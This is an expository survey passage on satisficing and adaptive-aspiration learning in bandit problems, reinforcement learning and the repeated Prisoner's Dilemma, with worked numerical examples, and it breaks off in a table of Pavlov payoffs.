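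where ρ is the arm's share of all pulls so far. This looks like a Bayesian estimate, which combines a prior guess with the data. The prior guess is the threshold, and it is the same for every arm. Its weight equals the number of pulls that have gone to the other arms. In an ordinary Bayesian estimate the weight of the prior is fixed, but here it grows for as long as the learner ignores the arm.

An abandoned arm's estimate drifts back toward the threshold, although the learner discards no data. One simulation used arms with means of 0.2 and 0.8 and a threshold of 0.6. The learner had to alternate between the arms for 100 rounds, then chose freely. If the poor arm averages exactly 0.2 over its 50 pulls, its estimate is 0.4 at the end of the forced phase and 0.58 by round 1,000, whereas an ordinary Bayesian estimate would not change once the arm was abandoned.

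This drift does no harm while the other arm is satisfactory, because that arm's estimate stays above 0.6. But if every arm falls short, the drift keeps making the learner return to neglected arms. The learner eventually divides its pulls so that all the accumulated shortfalls are about equal, so an arm's share of pulls is inversely proportional to its distance below the threshold. With means of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and a threshold of 1.0, the shares are about 65%, 22% and 13%. Standard regret then grows by nearly 0.1 a round forever, whereas UCB1 would gradually concentrate on the best arm.

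Their main experiment used eight arms that paid 1 or 0, with success rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. They ran 1,000 simulations with each of two thresholds. With the threshold halfway between the two best arms, RS had lower standard regret than SAT-UCB+. With a threshold of 1.0, which practically no arm can reach, regret rose linearly for both RS and Softsatisficing, a variant that picks each arm with a probability inversely proportional to its shortfall. Their regret curves almost coincided, as expected from the shares just described. A version of RS that lowered the threshold based on the evidence avoided most of this loss and did better than SAT-UCB+, although it has no theoretical guarantee.

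Endless searching can make sense when an animal will starve unless it finds a richer feeding ground, because the best of the inadequate ones it knows is of little use. Shinriki and colleagues suggest an experiment to test whether animals revalue options as their model predicts. In the model, making an animal hungrier should raise its estimate of feeding grounds it has abandoned. In rival models with a built-in rate of forgetting, such estimates return to a default that doesn't depend on hunger. They have not yet compared their model with behavioral data.

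### Good enough compared with the best

A threshold defined by its distance from the best arm can always be met. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) calls an arm satisfactory if its mean reward is within D of the best arm's, so the best arm always qualifies. The threshold can't be far too low either, because choosing a satisfactory arm loses at most D in expected reward per round.

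Their reason for satisficing is lack of time. Suppose there are K arms, each paying a fixed amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After t rounds, the chance that a learner has tried the best arm is at most t/K. With a million arms, that chance stays small for a very long time. But a learner that tries one arm after another needs ten tries on average to find one that pays at least 0.9, however many arms there are.

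Thompson sampling does badly here when there are vastly more arms than rounds. Some untried arm is almost certainly better than any the learner has found, so the learner keeps trying new ones and earns 0.5 on average.

Russo and Van Roy model impatience by multiplying the loss in round t by αᵗ, where the discount factor α is below 1. With α = 0.99, the future counts for about as much as 100 undiscounted rounds. As the number of arms goes to infinity, the discounted regret of Thompson sampling is 1/(2(1 − α)), which is 50. A satisficer can keep it to 1/√(1 − α), which is 10. Setting D to 0.1 shows roughly why. The search takes about ten rounds at an average loss of 0.5, for a total of 5. The arm the satisficer then keeps is 0.05 below the best on average, which adds another 5 over 100 rounds. A smaller D would make the search longer, and a larger one would make the final arm worse. A more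 patient learner should use a smaller D.

Their algorithm, satisficing Thompson sampling, extends this to random rewards. In each round, the learner draws a plausible mean for every arm it has tried. It pulls the earliest-tried arm whose draw is within D of the highest possible mean, and tries a new arm if no arm qualifies. When the number of arms is finite and the best mean is unknown, the learner draws a mean for every arm, including untried ones, and compares the draws with the highest of them. The threshold then changes from round to round with the learner's beliefs about the best arm. If D is zero, the method is ordinary Thompson sampling.

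Russo and Van Roy define "satisficing regret" differently. They set a threshold equal to the best mean minus D, subtract each period's reward from it, and take the discounted sum of the differences. Rewards above the threshold offset rewards below it, unlike in the formula used so far. Their measure therefore equals ordinary discounted regret minus a constant, D/(1 − α).

They bound it by the square root of

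Γ × I / (1 − α²)

Here, I is the amount of information needed to identify the satisfactory arm the learner is looking for, and Γ is the squared loss per unit of information gained. Identifying the best of K equally promising arms takes log K units, which grows without limit as arms are added. Identifying the first satisfactory arm takes at most 1 + log(1/δ) units, where δ is the fraction of arms that are satisfactory. For infinitely many arms, the resulting bound is of order 1/√(δ(1 − α)), apart from logarithmic factors. Russo and Van Roy proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

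They tested the approach on a simulated choice among 400 advertisements. An advertisement's revenue depended partly on two features it shared with others and partly on its individual appeal. Over the first 50 rounds, satisficing Thompson sampling earned an average of 1.21 per round, compared with 0.67 for ordinary Thompson sampling. A satisficer that ignored the shared features earned 0.79, so most of the advantage came from combining satisficing with inferences about untried advertisements.

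Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, give a similar bound without discounting. Over T rounds, standard regret is at most

√(2 × (2 + (1 + ln T)/p) × (1 + ln(1/p)) × T) + εT

where ε is the tolerance, called D above, and p is the probability that an arm is within ε of the best. The square root is the cost of finding a satisfactory arm and εT is the cost of settling for it. The number of arms doesn't appear. Take a million arms with means spread evenly between 0 and 1, a million rounds and a tolerance of 0.05. The bound is then about 99,000, or 0.1 a round, while choosing at random would cost 500,000. The usual bound for Thompson sampling grows with the number of arms, and in this case it exceeds a million, the most that any learner could lose.

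The bound assumes that arms are independent draws from the same distribution. Without such an assumption, relative satisficing may not help at all. Lu and colleagues note that if one arm gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0, the learner can only try them one by one. To use a relative threshold, a learner needs to know roughly how common good arms are, rather than what counts as good enough, which it would need to know to set a fixed threshold.

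### When arms change without warning

Even a well-placed threshold may not keep regret bounded if the arms' means change. In *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and Xie studied games with L segments. The means are constant within a segment and at least one arm's mean always exceeds the threshold, but the learner doesn't know when a new segment begins. With two or more segments, the lowest possible satisficing regret is of the order of L log T, where T is the length of the game, so a single change is enough to make regret grow with T.

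If the learner knew when the changes would happen, it could restart an ordinary satisficing algorithm each time, and its total regret would be of the order of L. The extra factor of log T comes from detecting the changes. Suppose one arm's mean reward is Δ above the threshold and the other's is Δ below it, and the arms swap mean rewards at an unknown time. The learner sees only that the rewards from its current arm have fallen, but runs of low rewards also happen by chance, and a longer game has more of them. To keep false alarms rare over T rounds, the learner needs evidence from about (log T)/Δ² pulls. After a real change, it loses Δ on each of these pulls, or about (log T)/Δ in total.

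The proof that no method can avoid this loss is different for two segments than for three or more. With at least three, the arms can swap roles for a short period and then swap back. A learner that made very few mistakes would have to switch arms for just that period, so an observer could tell from its choices alone when the period occurred. But if the period is short enough, the rewards don't contain enough information to locate it among the many possible times. The number of unavoidable mistakes therefore grows with log T.

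When there is only one change, a learner that is almost certain its arm is satisfactory learns almost nothing from pulling it again. Only a pull with a real chance of being a mistake gives much information about whether the change has happened. Locating the change among many possible times takes an amount of information proportional to log T, and the learner has to incur regret to get it.

Zhang and colleagues also designed an algorithm that achieves this rate. It tries the arms in turn until one has a lower confidence bound of at least τ, then stays with that arm until its upper confidence bound falls below τ. It computes both bounds from the arm's last 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rewards and uses whichever set gives the clearest evidence, so it can detect a recent decline even in an arm that did well long ago.

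The logarithm increases regret only modestly. Known algorithms that try to keep up with the best arm in every segment have regret of roughly order √(LT), although that bound, unlike the satisficing bound, holds however close together the arms' means are.

Simple-Sat keeps its constant bound however many changes there are, provided that one arm stays above the threshold throughout and no arm falls from above the threshold to below it. Poor arms may improve, and good ones may get better or worse as long as they stay above the threshold. Old data can make an arm look worse than it now is, but any arm that was satisfactory still is. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that these conditions are necessary, and which other conditions would suffice is still an open question.

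### Limited budgets and lasting consequences

In all these problems, the learner can repeat a satisfactory choice as often as it likes, but a retailer with limited stock can't. Suppose it has 500 units for 1,000 rounds. One price earns 0.9 and uses one unit per round on average, and another earns 0.3 and uses 0.2 units. Charging the first price in half the rounds and selling nothing in the rest averages 0.45 per round. Charging the second price throughout averages 0.3. Charging the first price 37.5% of the time and the second otherwise uses half a unit per round on average and earns 0.525, so the retailer can reach a threshold of 0.5 only by mixing prices. In *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, Feng, Ma and Zhu therefore apply the threshold to mixtures of arms rather than to single arms.

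Budgets create two further problems. When there is no budget, a learner with low standard regret can't often have fallen far short, because no choice has a higher mean than the best arm. The first problem is that a learner with a budget can overspend in some rounds and earn more than the best mixture that fits the budget, which makes up for poor rounds in standard regret but not in satisficing regret. The second is that even a mixture that fits the budget on average may, through bad luck, use it up early, and every remaining round then adds the whole threshold to satisficing regret.

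SELECTwK deals with the second problem by reserving part of the budget from the start. It searches for candidates in stages, as SELECT does. Each candidate is an average of the mixtures that the underlying bandit algorithm used, combined with some rounds of doing nothing. The learner drops a candidate if it fails SELECT's test, or if the upper confidence bound on its use of any resource exceeds the budget per round. Satisficing regret stays bounded if the budget is proportional to the length of the game and some mixture within the budget exceeds the threshold. If no such mixture exists, standard regret is about as low as the underlying algorithm's.

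Hajiabolhassan and Ortner allow choices to have lasting consequences. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the learner is in one of several states, and its action affects its reward and the state it moves to. It therefore has to judge policies, which specify an action for every state, by their long-run average reward. They assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

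In Hajiabolhassan and Ortner's algorithm SAT-RL, the learner estimates rewards and transitions from its experience and finds the policy that would be best if those estimates were correct. If that policy's estimated average reward reaches the threshold, the learner follows it for a while and then checks again. Otherwise it collects more data on every action in every state. Expected satisficing regret stays bounded if the best policy exceeds the threshold. The bound rises steeply with the time needed to travel between distant states, since the learner may take many steps to return to a state it needs to test. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner suspect that part of this increase comes from their method of proof. A second algorithm, SAT-UCRL, also handles the case where no policy reaches the threshold, and there it does about as well as UCRL2, a standard maximizing algorithm for such problems.

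Some AI safety researchers use fixed aspirations to specify what an agent should do, rather than to spare it the search for the best option. The SatisfIA project, according to *Aspiration-based designs 1: Informal introduction*, develops agents that fulfill goals given as constraints, called aspirations, instead of maximizing an objective function. The simplest goal is to make the expected value of some variable equal a target. *Aspiration-based designs 2: Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes an algorithm that does this by passing the aspiration from one time step to the next, and proves that it works whenever the goal is feasible. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the approach to several criteria without combining them into a single score. The agent already has a model of its environment and must bring the expected totals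 into a given range, the aspiration set. Many policies can usually do this, so the agent chooses among them by further criteria of performance and safety. Unlike a bandit learner's threshold, such a range can rule out results that are too high as well as too low.

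## Aspirations that follow experience when one learner faces nature

A learner with a fixed threshold may stay forever with an arm that is satisfactory but not the best. An adaptive aspiration can lead the learner to the best arm, which is the optimum when there is no other player, depending on how the aspiration changes and what the learner remembers about each arm.

### Realistic but ambitious aspirations

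Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Case-Based Optimization* (1996) gives the most favorable answer. Their learner follows case-based decision theory, in which people judge an option by how it turned out in similar situations, without assigning probabilities to future outcomes. In a bandit problem every round is the same situation, and the learner chooses as in risk-sensitive satisficing. It pulls the arm with the highest score, n × (E − A), where n is the number of times the arm has been pulled, E is its average payoff and A is the aspiration level. An untried arm scores zero.

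The aspiration A changes over time, unlike a fixed threshold, and each change affects how both old and new payoffs are judged. For example, a past payoff of 5 is a surplus of 1 when A is 4 but a shortfall of 1 when A rises to 6.

Gilboa and Schmeidler call an aspiration "realistic" if it moves toward the best average the learner has found so far:

A(t) = α × A(t − 1) + (1 − α) × best average so far

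The number α is between 0 and 1, and a higher α means slower adjustment. The aspiration follows the best arm's record rather than the latest payoff.

An aspiration can be "ambitious" in two ways. It can start very high, or the learner can raise it from time to time, setting it to the best average so far plus a fixed amount h. Gilboa and Schmeidler describe a person who still sometimes asks, "Why can't I do better than that?" These increases never stop, but they become so rare that their share of all rounds approaches zero. For example, if the learner raises its aspiration in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it does so 10 times in the first hundred rounds and 1,000 times in the first million.

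### Two arms that pay 5 and 8

An example without randomness shows why ambition matters. One arm always yields 5 and the other always yields 8. The learner starts on the first arm with an aspiration of 4, and α is 0.9.

After one pull, the aspiration rises to 4.1. The 5 arm has a score of 0.9 and the untried 8 arm has a score of 0, so the learner stays. The aspiration keeps rising toward 5 but never reaches it, so the 5 arm's score stays positive. The learner never tries the other arm and gets 3 less than it could in every round.

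Now suppose that after ten pulls the learner raises its aspiration to 6, the best average so far plus 1. The 5 arm's score drops to −10, and the learner tries the 8 arm. The best average is now 8, so the aspiration rises to 6.2. The 8 arm now scores 1.8 and the 5 arm −12. From then on the aspiration rises toward 8 without reaching it, and the learner stays with the 8 arm.

One push was enough here, and further pushes only reduce the learner's earnings. Suppose the next one comes after 1,000 pulls of the 8 arm and raises the aspiration to 9. The 8 arm's score is now −1,000, while the 5 arm's is only −40 because the learner has pulled it just ten times. The learner goes back to the 5 arm and pulls it 22 times before the aspiration is close enough to 8 for the 8 arm to have the higher score again. It earns 66 less over those pulls than it would have by staying with the 8 arm. Like any maximizer,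 the learner has to keep making such checks and losing some earnings to them, but it can make them rare.

### The two theorems

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved one theorem for each kind of ambition. Both theorems assume finitely many arms, each with a fixed payoff distribution that has a finite mean and variance.

The first theorem states that for any set of arms and any probability below 1, there is a starting aspiration high enough that the share of pulls going to the best arms approaches 100% with at least that probability.

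Suppose the aspiration in the example starts at 100. Both arms fall short, by 95 and 92, and the learner switches between them. It pulls each arm roughly in inverse proportion to its shortfall, so at first it divides its pulls almost evenly. The aspiration then falls toward 8. If it stayed at 8.1, the shortfalls would be 3.1 and 0.1, and the 8 arm would get 97% of the pulls. As the aspiration gets closer to 8, this share approaches 100%.

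With random payoffs, the aspiration must stay high until the learner has pulled every arm often enough for the averages to be reliable. If the learner adjusts quickly, this can require a very high starting level. For two arms with payoffs between 0 and 1, if 100 pulls of each are enough, the proof keeps the aspiration high for 400 rounds. A starting level of about 3 is sufficient if α is 0.999, but the formula in the proof gives about 4 × 10¹⁸ if α is 0.9. A lower level might also work, since the formula isn't meant to give the lowest possible one. But no starting level is high enough for every possible set of arms.

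The second theorem, about repeated pushes, shows that the share of pulls going to the best arms approaches 100% with probability 1, whatever the arms and the starting aspiration. Gilboa and Schmeidler conclude that repeatedly raising the aspiration matters more than starting with a high one.

The proof first shows that the learner never abandons an arm for good. At each push, the aspiration exceeds every arm's average by at least h, so an arm with n pulls has a score of −hn or lower. The scores of the arms in regular use, measured at the pushes, therefore fall without limit as n grows. An abandoned arm's score stays above some fixed level, because the learner has pulled it only a finite number of times, so at some push it will have the highest score.

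The learner keeps pulling every arm, so each arm's average converges to its true mean. Between pushes, the aspiration settles close to the highest mean. Each pull of an inferior arm then adds a definite shortfall to that arm's score, while the best arm's average shortfall is close to zero. The learner therefore chooses an inferior arm only if it has pulled that arm far less often than the best one. The pushes disturb this pattern but are too rare to affect the long-run shares.

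This learner ends up optimizing, although it never compares the arms' means directly. Its standard regret grows without bound because it returns to every inferior arm infinitely often. Regret per round goes to zero, but the theorem doesn't give a rate.

The pushes are arguably just a form of exploration, and Gilboa and Schmeidler accept much of this view. They compare ambition to the random noise in simulated annealing, an optimization method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. In their model, realism leads the learner to the best of the arms it has tried often enough, and ambition makes it try the others.

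### When the result fails

Without ambition, the learner may choose an arm at random in the first round and keep it forever, as in the example that started at 4. Without realism, a learner with a very high aspiration is never satisfied and searches endlessly, as risk-sensitive satisficing does when its threshold is unreachable. If the aspiration stays at 100, the learner pulls the 8 arm only about 51% of the time.

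It also matters that the learner uses averages to set its aspiration but cumulative scores to choose an arm. If it used averages for both, which Gilboa and Schmeidler considered, it might never return to an arm with unlucky early payoffs. Suppose the better of two arms pays 0 on its first pull, and the other arm has already paid something. Raising the aspiration lowers E − A by the same amount for both arms, so their ranking doesn't change. With cumulative scores, raising the aspiration lowers the score more for the arm with more pulls, so the learner can switch to the other arm. Using cumulative scores for both doesn't work either, because the aspiration may never settle.

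Gilboa and Schmeidler defend the mixture with the example of someone who eats out every day. If a visitor asks for the best restaurant in town, this person names the one with the best average, but may eat somewhere else that evening because they ate at that one yesterday. The average measures how good a restaurant is, while the cumulative score measures what the diner wants now, including a taste for habit or variety.

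The first theorem also assumes that the learner reevaluates old payoffs when its aspiration changes. The theorem fails if the learner remembers only how satisfying each payoff felt at the time, because the best arm may do so badly against a very high early aspiration that the learner never tries it again. The second theorem still holds, because repeated upward pushes to the aspiration eventually make the other arms look bad too.

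Both theorems also require a finite number of arms. With infinitely many, a learner with a high aspiration keeps trying new ones, because an untried arm's score of zero is higher than the negative score of any arm whose payoffs have fallen short of the aspiration.

### When options resemble each other

Most choices with infinitely many options have some structure. A seller who has tried a price of $20 has a good idea of what would happen at $20.01. In case-based decision theory, a payoff can therefore count toward the scores of other options, weighted by their similarity to the one tried. Gilboa and Schmeidler expected their optimality result to carry over to this case, but didn't prove it.

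Guerdjikova (2008), in *Case-based learning with different similarity functions*, showed that in general it does not. If the similarity function is concave, the learner ends up choosing only corner options, such as the lowest or highest possible price.

A calculation, not taken from Guerdjikova's paper, suggests why. Suppose prices can range from $1 to $3, and a seller has tried $1 and $3 ten times each, falling short of the aspiration by 1 each time. Let d be the distance between two prices as a fraction of the range, and let their similarity be 1 − d². The two corner prices have a similarity of 0, so each has a score of −10. A price of $2 has a similarity of 0.75 to both, so its score is 0.75 × (−20), or −15. Although the seller has never tried $2, it scores worse than either corner because its score counts the shortfalls at both. The seller therefore won't try $2, even if it is the best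 price.

If similarity is instead (1 − d)², the function is convex and falls off quickly at first. The middle price then has a similarity of only 0.25 to each corner and a score of −5, so the seller tries it next. This fits Guerdjikova's positive result that adding convex regions to the similarity function and changing how the aspiration adapts restores optimality. A sufficiently convex function brings the learner as close to the best choice as desired.

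### Win-stay, lose-shift with two coins

Gilboa and Schmeidler's learner remembers how often it has pulled each arm and the arm's average payoff. A much simpler satisficer remembers only its last choice and payoff. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) studied a player who tosses one of two biased coins in each round, winning $1 for heads and nothing for tails. The player picks the first coin at random, then keeps the same coin after heads and switches after tails. This is win-stay, lose-shift with an aspiration above 0 and at most 1.

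If the coins land heads with probabilities a and b, the player's average winnings per toss approach

(a + b − 2ab) / (2 − a − b)

For coins that succeed 70% and 40% of the time, this is 0.54/0.9, or 60 cents. The player therefore tosses the better coin two thirds of the time, since 0.4 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.6. The same share follows from how long the player stays with each coin. The better coin fails in 30% of tosses, so a stay lasts 3.3 tosses on average. The worse coin fails in 60%, so a stay lasts 1.7 tosses, half as long.

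Always tossing the better coin would earn 70 cents. Robbins calculated that the loss from ignorance under this rule is at most 17.2 cents per toss. The loss reaches that maximum when one coin never lands heads and the other does so about 58.6% of the time. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks with it can lose up to 50 cents per toss on average.

An adaptive aspiration wouldn't help this player. If it starts between 0 and 1 and moves part of the way toward each payoff, it always stays between 0 and 1. The player is therefore still satisfied by every heads and disappointed by every tails, and makes the same choices as before.

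The "win-stay" half of the rule is sound. In *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit*, Berry proved that if an arm was the right choice and it succeeded, it is the right choice again (the stay-on-a-winner rule). The proof assumes that the player wants as many successes as possible and has independent prior beliefs about the two arms. The mistake is switching after every failure, because even the better arm often fails.

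Robbins also described a rule that does find the better coin. The player tosses each coin at prearranged dates, which continue forever but become increasingly rare. In all other rounds, the player tosses the coin with the better average so far. With probability 1, the average winnings per toss approach those of the better coin. The forced tosses serve the same purpose as the pushes in Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, and both methods rely on averages that become more accurate over time.

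### Aspirations that follow each payoff

Börgers and Sarin (2000), in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, studied a learner that changes its behavior gradually. A payoff above the aspiration makes the learner more likely to repeat its choice, and a payoff below the aspiration makes it less likely. The aspiration moves toward the payoffs the learner receives.

They found that this adjustment can help in the long run because it may keep the learner from being dissatisfied with even the best option. But it also leads to what they call probability matching, in which the learner keeps dividing its choices among the options instead of settling on the best one. The working-paper version, *Naive Reinforcement Learning With Endogenous Aspiration*, specifies that this happens in a large class of decision problems.

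The two coins can illustrate both effects, although the example is not from their paper. Call the coins arms, and let q be the probability of choosing the arm the learner has just pulled. After a payoff x, the learner changes q as follows, where θ is a small step size:

- If x is at least A, it adds θ(x − A)(1 − q).
- If x is below A, it subtracts θ(A − x)q.

Let p be the probability of choosing the better arm, which succeeds 70% of the time. For an aspiration between 0 and 1, four events are possible.

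| Event | Probability | Change in p, divided by θ |
|---|---|---|
| Better arm succeeds | 0.7p | +(1 − A)(1 − p) |
| Better arm fails | 0.3p | −Ap |
| Worse arm succeeds | 0.4(1 − p) | −(1 − A)p |
| Worse arm fails | 0.6(1 − p) | +A(1 − p) |

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding them up gives the expected change in p, again divided by θ:

0.3(1 − A)p(1 − p) − 0.3Ap² + 0.6A(1 − p)²

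With a fixed aspiration of 0, only the first term remains. It is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so the expected motion is toward the better arm.

With a fixed aspiration of 0.5, the expression simplifies to 0.3 − 0.45p. This is zero when p is 2/3, positive below and negative above, so the learner drifts toward choosing the better arm two thirds of the time, the same share as under win-stay, lose-shift.

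Now let the aspiration follow the payoffs. Once it has caught up with the learner's average payoff, A equals 0.4 + 0.3p. Substituting this into the expression, dividing by 0.3 and setting the result to zero gives

0.8 − 0.4p − 1.7p² + 0.6p³ = 0

The solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.64. The aspiration settles near 0.59, which is the average payoff from this mixture of choices and well below the better arm's 0.7.

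The table compares these cases with fixed aspirations of 1 and 2. With an aspiration of 2, even a success is disappointing, so the learner moves away from the action it just took.

| Aspiration | Long-run share of the better arm | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 100% | 0.70 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 67% | 0.60 |
| Fixed at 1 | 59% | 0.58 |
| Fixed at 2 | 53% | 0.56 |
| Follows average payoff | 64% | 0.59 |

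Adjustment helps a learner that starts with an aspiration of 2 and hurts one that starts with an aspiration of 0. In this example, a learner does best if its aspiration is so low that it is never disappointed. For Gilboa and Schmeidler's learner, by contrast, low aspirations are the main danger.

A learner that can be disappointed never becomes certain to choose the better arm. If p were 1, successes could not raise it, but the three failures in every ten pulls would still lower it. Smaller steps reduce the random fluctuations of p around its resting point of 64%, but they don't move that point.

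### How close this is to matching

The 64% share in this example happens to match what a learner would get by choosing each arm in proportion to its success rate, since 0.7/1.1 is about 0.64. With success rates of 90% and 10%, a proportional learner would choose the better arm 90% of the time, but the calculation that produced the 64% gives 82%.

*An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching* (2000) notes conflicting views on what "probability matching" means and on whether the data are valid. Rivas (2011), in *Probability Matching and Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as choosing each action as often as that action is the best choice. Suppose a person guesses which of two lamps will light up, and the left one does so in 70% of rounds. A matcher guesses "left" 70% of the time and is correct in 58% of rounds (0.7² + 0.3²), whereas someone who always guessed "left" would be correct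 in 70%.

Rivas showed that reinforcement learning can produce probability matching. Suppose the left lamp lights up 70% of the time, and a learner guesses "left" with probability p. After seeing which lamp lit up, it moves p a fraction θ of the way toward 1 if it was the left lamp and toward 0 if it was the right. The expected change is θ(0.7 − p), so p tends toward 0.7. If θ is large, p jumps around with each result and only the overall frequency of guesses matches the lamps, whereas a small θ keeps p itself close to 0.7. This illustrates Rivas's finding that slow learning leads to matching in choice probabilities as well as in frequencies.

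The learner in this example sees what the other guess would have earned, so it has more information than a bandit learner. Even so, Rivas proved that no rule in a class called quasi-linear reinforcement learning is optimal in every environment of this kind.

### Averages and single payoffs

Gilboa and Schmeidler's learner and Börgers and Sarin's learner both revise their aspirations with experience, but they use their payoffs very differently. Suppose the better arm has succeeded in 700 of 1,000 pulls and now fails. For Gilboa and Schmeidler's learner, the arm's average drops from 0.7 to 0.6993. The aspiration follows the averages, so the failure has little lasting effect. For Börgers and Sarin's learner, the failure lowers the probability of choosing the arm by as much as an earlier failure would have, given the same aspiration and probability. This learner keeps no record of the earlier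 pulls apart from its current aspiration and choice probabilities.

A learner whose aspiration follows its own payoffs can reach the best option instead of matching, as DellaVigna and LiCalzi (2001) show in *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world*. Their learner already knows each option's payoff distribution, and in every round it picks the option most likely to meet its target. On average, that target equals the mean of all its past payoffs.

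Their result requires payoffs to be distributed symmetrically around their means. Suppose two options have mean payoffs of 5 and 8, and the learner has chosen the first for so long that its target is about 5. The first option then meets the target about half the time, and the second more than half the time, so the learner switches. More generally, whenever the target is below the highest mean, the learner chooses an option whose mean is above the target, which pulls the target up. If the target is above the highest mean, payoffs below the target bring it down. DellaVigna and LiCalzi proved that the target converges to the highest mean with probability 1 if the upward pull doesn't become too weak.

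With lopsided payoffs, the target can settle at a level that favors the worse option. In one counterexample, the first option has normally distributed payoffs with mean 0 and standard deviation 20. The second pays −1 90% of the time and 10 otherwise, so its mean is 0.1. With a target of 0, the first option succeeds half the time and the second only a tenth of the time. The learner ends up with the first option, although the second pays more on average.

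In the other counterexample, the second option pays 1 with probability 90% and 11 otherwise, for a mean of 2. It always meets a target of 1 or less, so the learner chooses it until the learner's average payoff rises above 1. The first option then has the better chance of meeting the target, so the learner switches, its average falls, and it switches back. These cycles continue forever and get longer on average.

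Reacting to single payoffs isn't always harmful either. In *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004) looked for rules that improve on average from each period to the next, for a learner with little prior information or feedback. A rule is "absolutely expedient" if the learner's expected payoff rises, and "monotone" if the probability of choosing a best action rises. They found many such rules, all related to the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory, in which an option's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the current average. With only two actions, one absolutely expedient rule dominates all the others.

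The coin example with a fixed aspiration of 0 has this form. The better arm's average payoff exceeds the learner's current average by 0.3(1 − p), and multiplying this by p gives 0.3p(1 − p), the expected change found above. With an aspiration of 0.5, the rule lacks both properties, because a learner that chooses the better arm more than two thirds of the time can expect to do worse in the next round.

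The difference comes from how the learner treats disappointments. In the example, a success changes q by an amount proportional to 1 − q and a failure by an amount proportional to q. If both changes were proportional to 1 − q, the expected change would be 0.3p(1 − p) whatever the aspiration. But a failure could then push the probability of a rarely chosen arm below zero, so this correction doesn't always work.

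Improving on average doesn't guarantee that every learner finds the best arm. With an aspiration of 0, a lucky run on the worse arm can make a learner almost certain to choose it. Failures don't lower this probability, and successes on the better arm become rare because the learner hardly ever pulls it. Smaller steps make this less likely but slow learning.

### Learners with limited memory

Gilboa and Schmeidler's result depends on records that go back to the first round. Suppose a learner remembers only the last ten payoffs from each arm and chooses the arm with the higher average. The chance that the better coin fails on any given ten tosses in a row is only about 6 in a million, but in an endless game such runs keep happening. If the learner remembers even one success with the other coin, it will switch by the end of such a run. With a complete memory, ten failures matter less as the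 record grows.

Limited memory causes problems even for learners that see the payoff of every option, including the ones they didn't choose. In *Online Learning with Bounded Recall*, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2022) studied rules that depend only on the last M rounds. They showed that an obvious approach, applying a standard rule that favors options with good past averages to those rounds alone, leaves a constant regret per round. They also constructed a different limited-memory rule that does better.

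Forgetting can also be random. *Reinforcement with Fading Memories* models a learner whose past rewards disappear from memory at a constant rate, and who chooses actions roughly in proportion to the rewards it still remembers. The paper gives formulas for the long-run shares of the actions when memories last a long time. In *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2026), people recall a random subset of their experiences. Their choices can therefore remain random in the long run, as if their tastes varied from one occasion to the next, and they react too little to large samples. The learners in these two papers don't compare payoffs with an aspiration, so inconsistent choices alone are not evidence of an aspiration that follows experience. *Long-run choice anomalies in reinforcement learning with bounded memory* (Giffin and Lillethun, 2025) studies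 limited memory in reinforcement learners like those Börgers and Sarin studied.

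## Win-stay, lose-shift in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Win-stay, lose-shift is a poor way to choose between two biased coins because the player abandons the better coin after every loss. The rule can work much better when two players use it against each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. With suitable aspiration levels, they reach the highest joint payoff and return to it soon after a mistake.

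Win-stay, lose-shift is the simplest possible form of aspiration learning. The aspiration is fixed, and the player always switches actions after a payoff below it. In *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, Masuda and Nakamura (2011) treat the rule as a limiting case of Bush–Mosteller learning, in which a single payoff makes the player certain to repeat or drop an action.

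Researchers also call the rule Pavlov when the aspiration lies between P and R (1 and 3 in the examples here). *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) suggests that "Skinner" would have been a better name, because the player learns from the consequences of its own actions.

A player with an aspiration of 2 is satisfied with a payoff of 3 or 4 and repeats its action, but is dissatisfied with a payoff of 0 or 1 and switches. It therefore cooperates after any round in which both players chose the same action and defects after any round in which they chose different actions.

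### One mistake, three aspirations

Suppose both players mean to cooperate, but Row defects by mistake. The table shows what happens next if both have the same aspiration. C means cooperate, D means defect, and Row's action is listed first.

| Round | A = 2 | A = 0.5 | A = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Row's mistake) | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 2 | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| 3 | C, C | D, D | C, C |
| 4 | C, C | D, D | D, D |
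| 5 | C, C | D, D | C, C |

The first two rounds are the same in all three cases. Row gets 4 and keeps defecting, while Column gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, and their next moves depend on whether 1 is good enough.

With an aspiration of 2, the payoff from mutual defection is too low, so both players switch back to cooperating, earn 3 each per round and keep cooperating. Over the first two rounds, Row earns 5 and Column earns 1, instead of 6 each, so the pair loses 6 points in total because of the mistake.

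With an aspiration of 0.5, a payoff of 1 is satisfactory, so mutual defection persists. If a second mistake makes Row cooperate, Row gets 0 and goes back to defecting, while Column gets 4 and keeps defecting. Cooperation resumes only if both players cooperate by mistake in the same round.

With an aspiration of 3.5, both players are dissatisfied even when they cooperate. They switch after every round, so they alternate between getting 3 each and 1 each.

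*Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (Tanabe and Masuda, 2011) gives formulas for the long-run averages when mistakes are rare. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the results are as follows.

| Aspiration of both players | Satisfactory payoffs | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | all | 2 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 1, 3, 4 | 1 |
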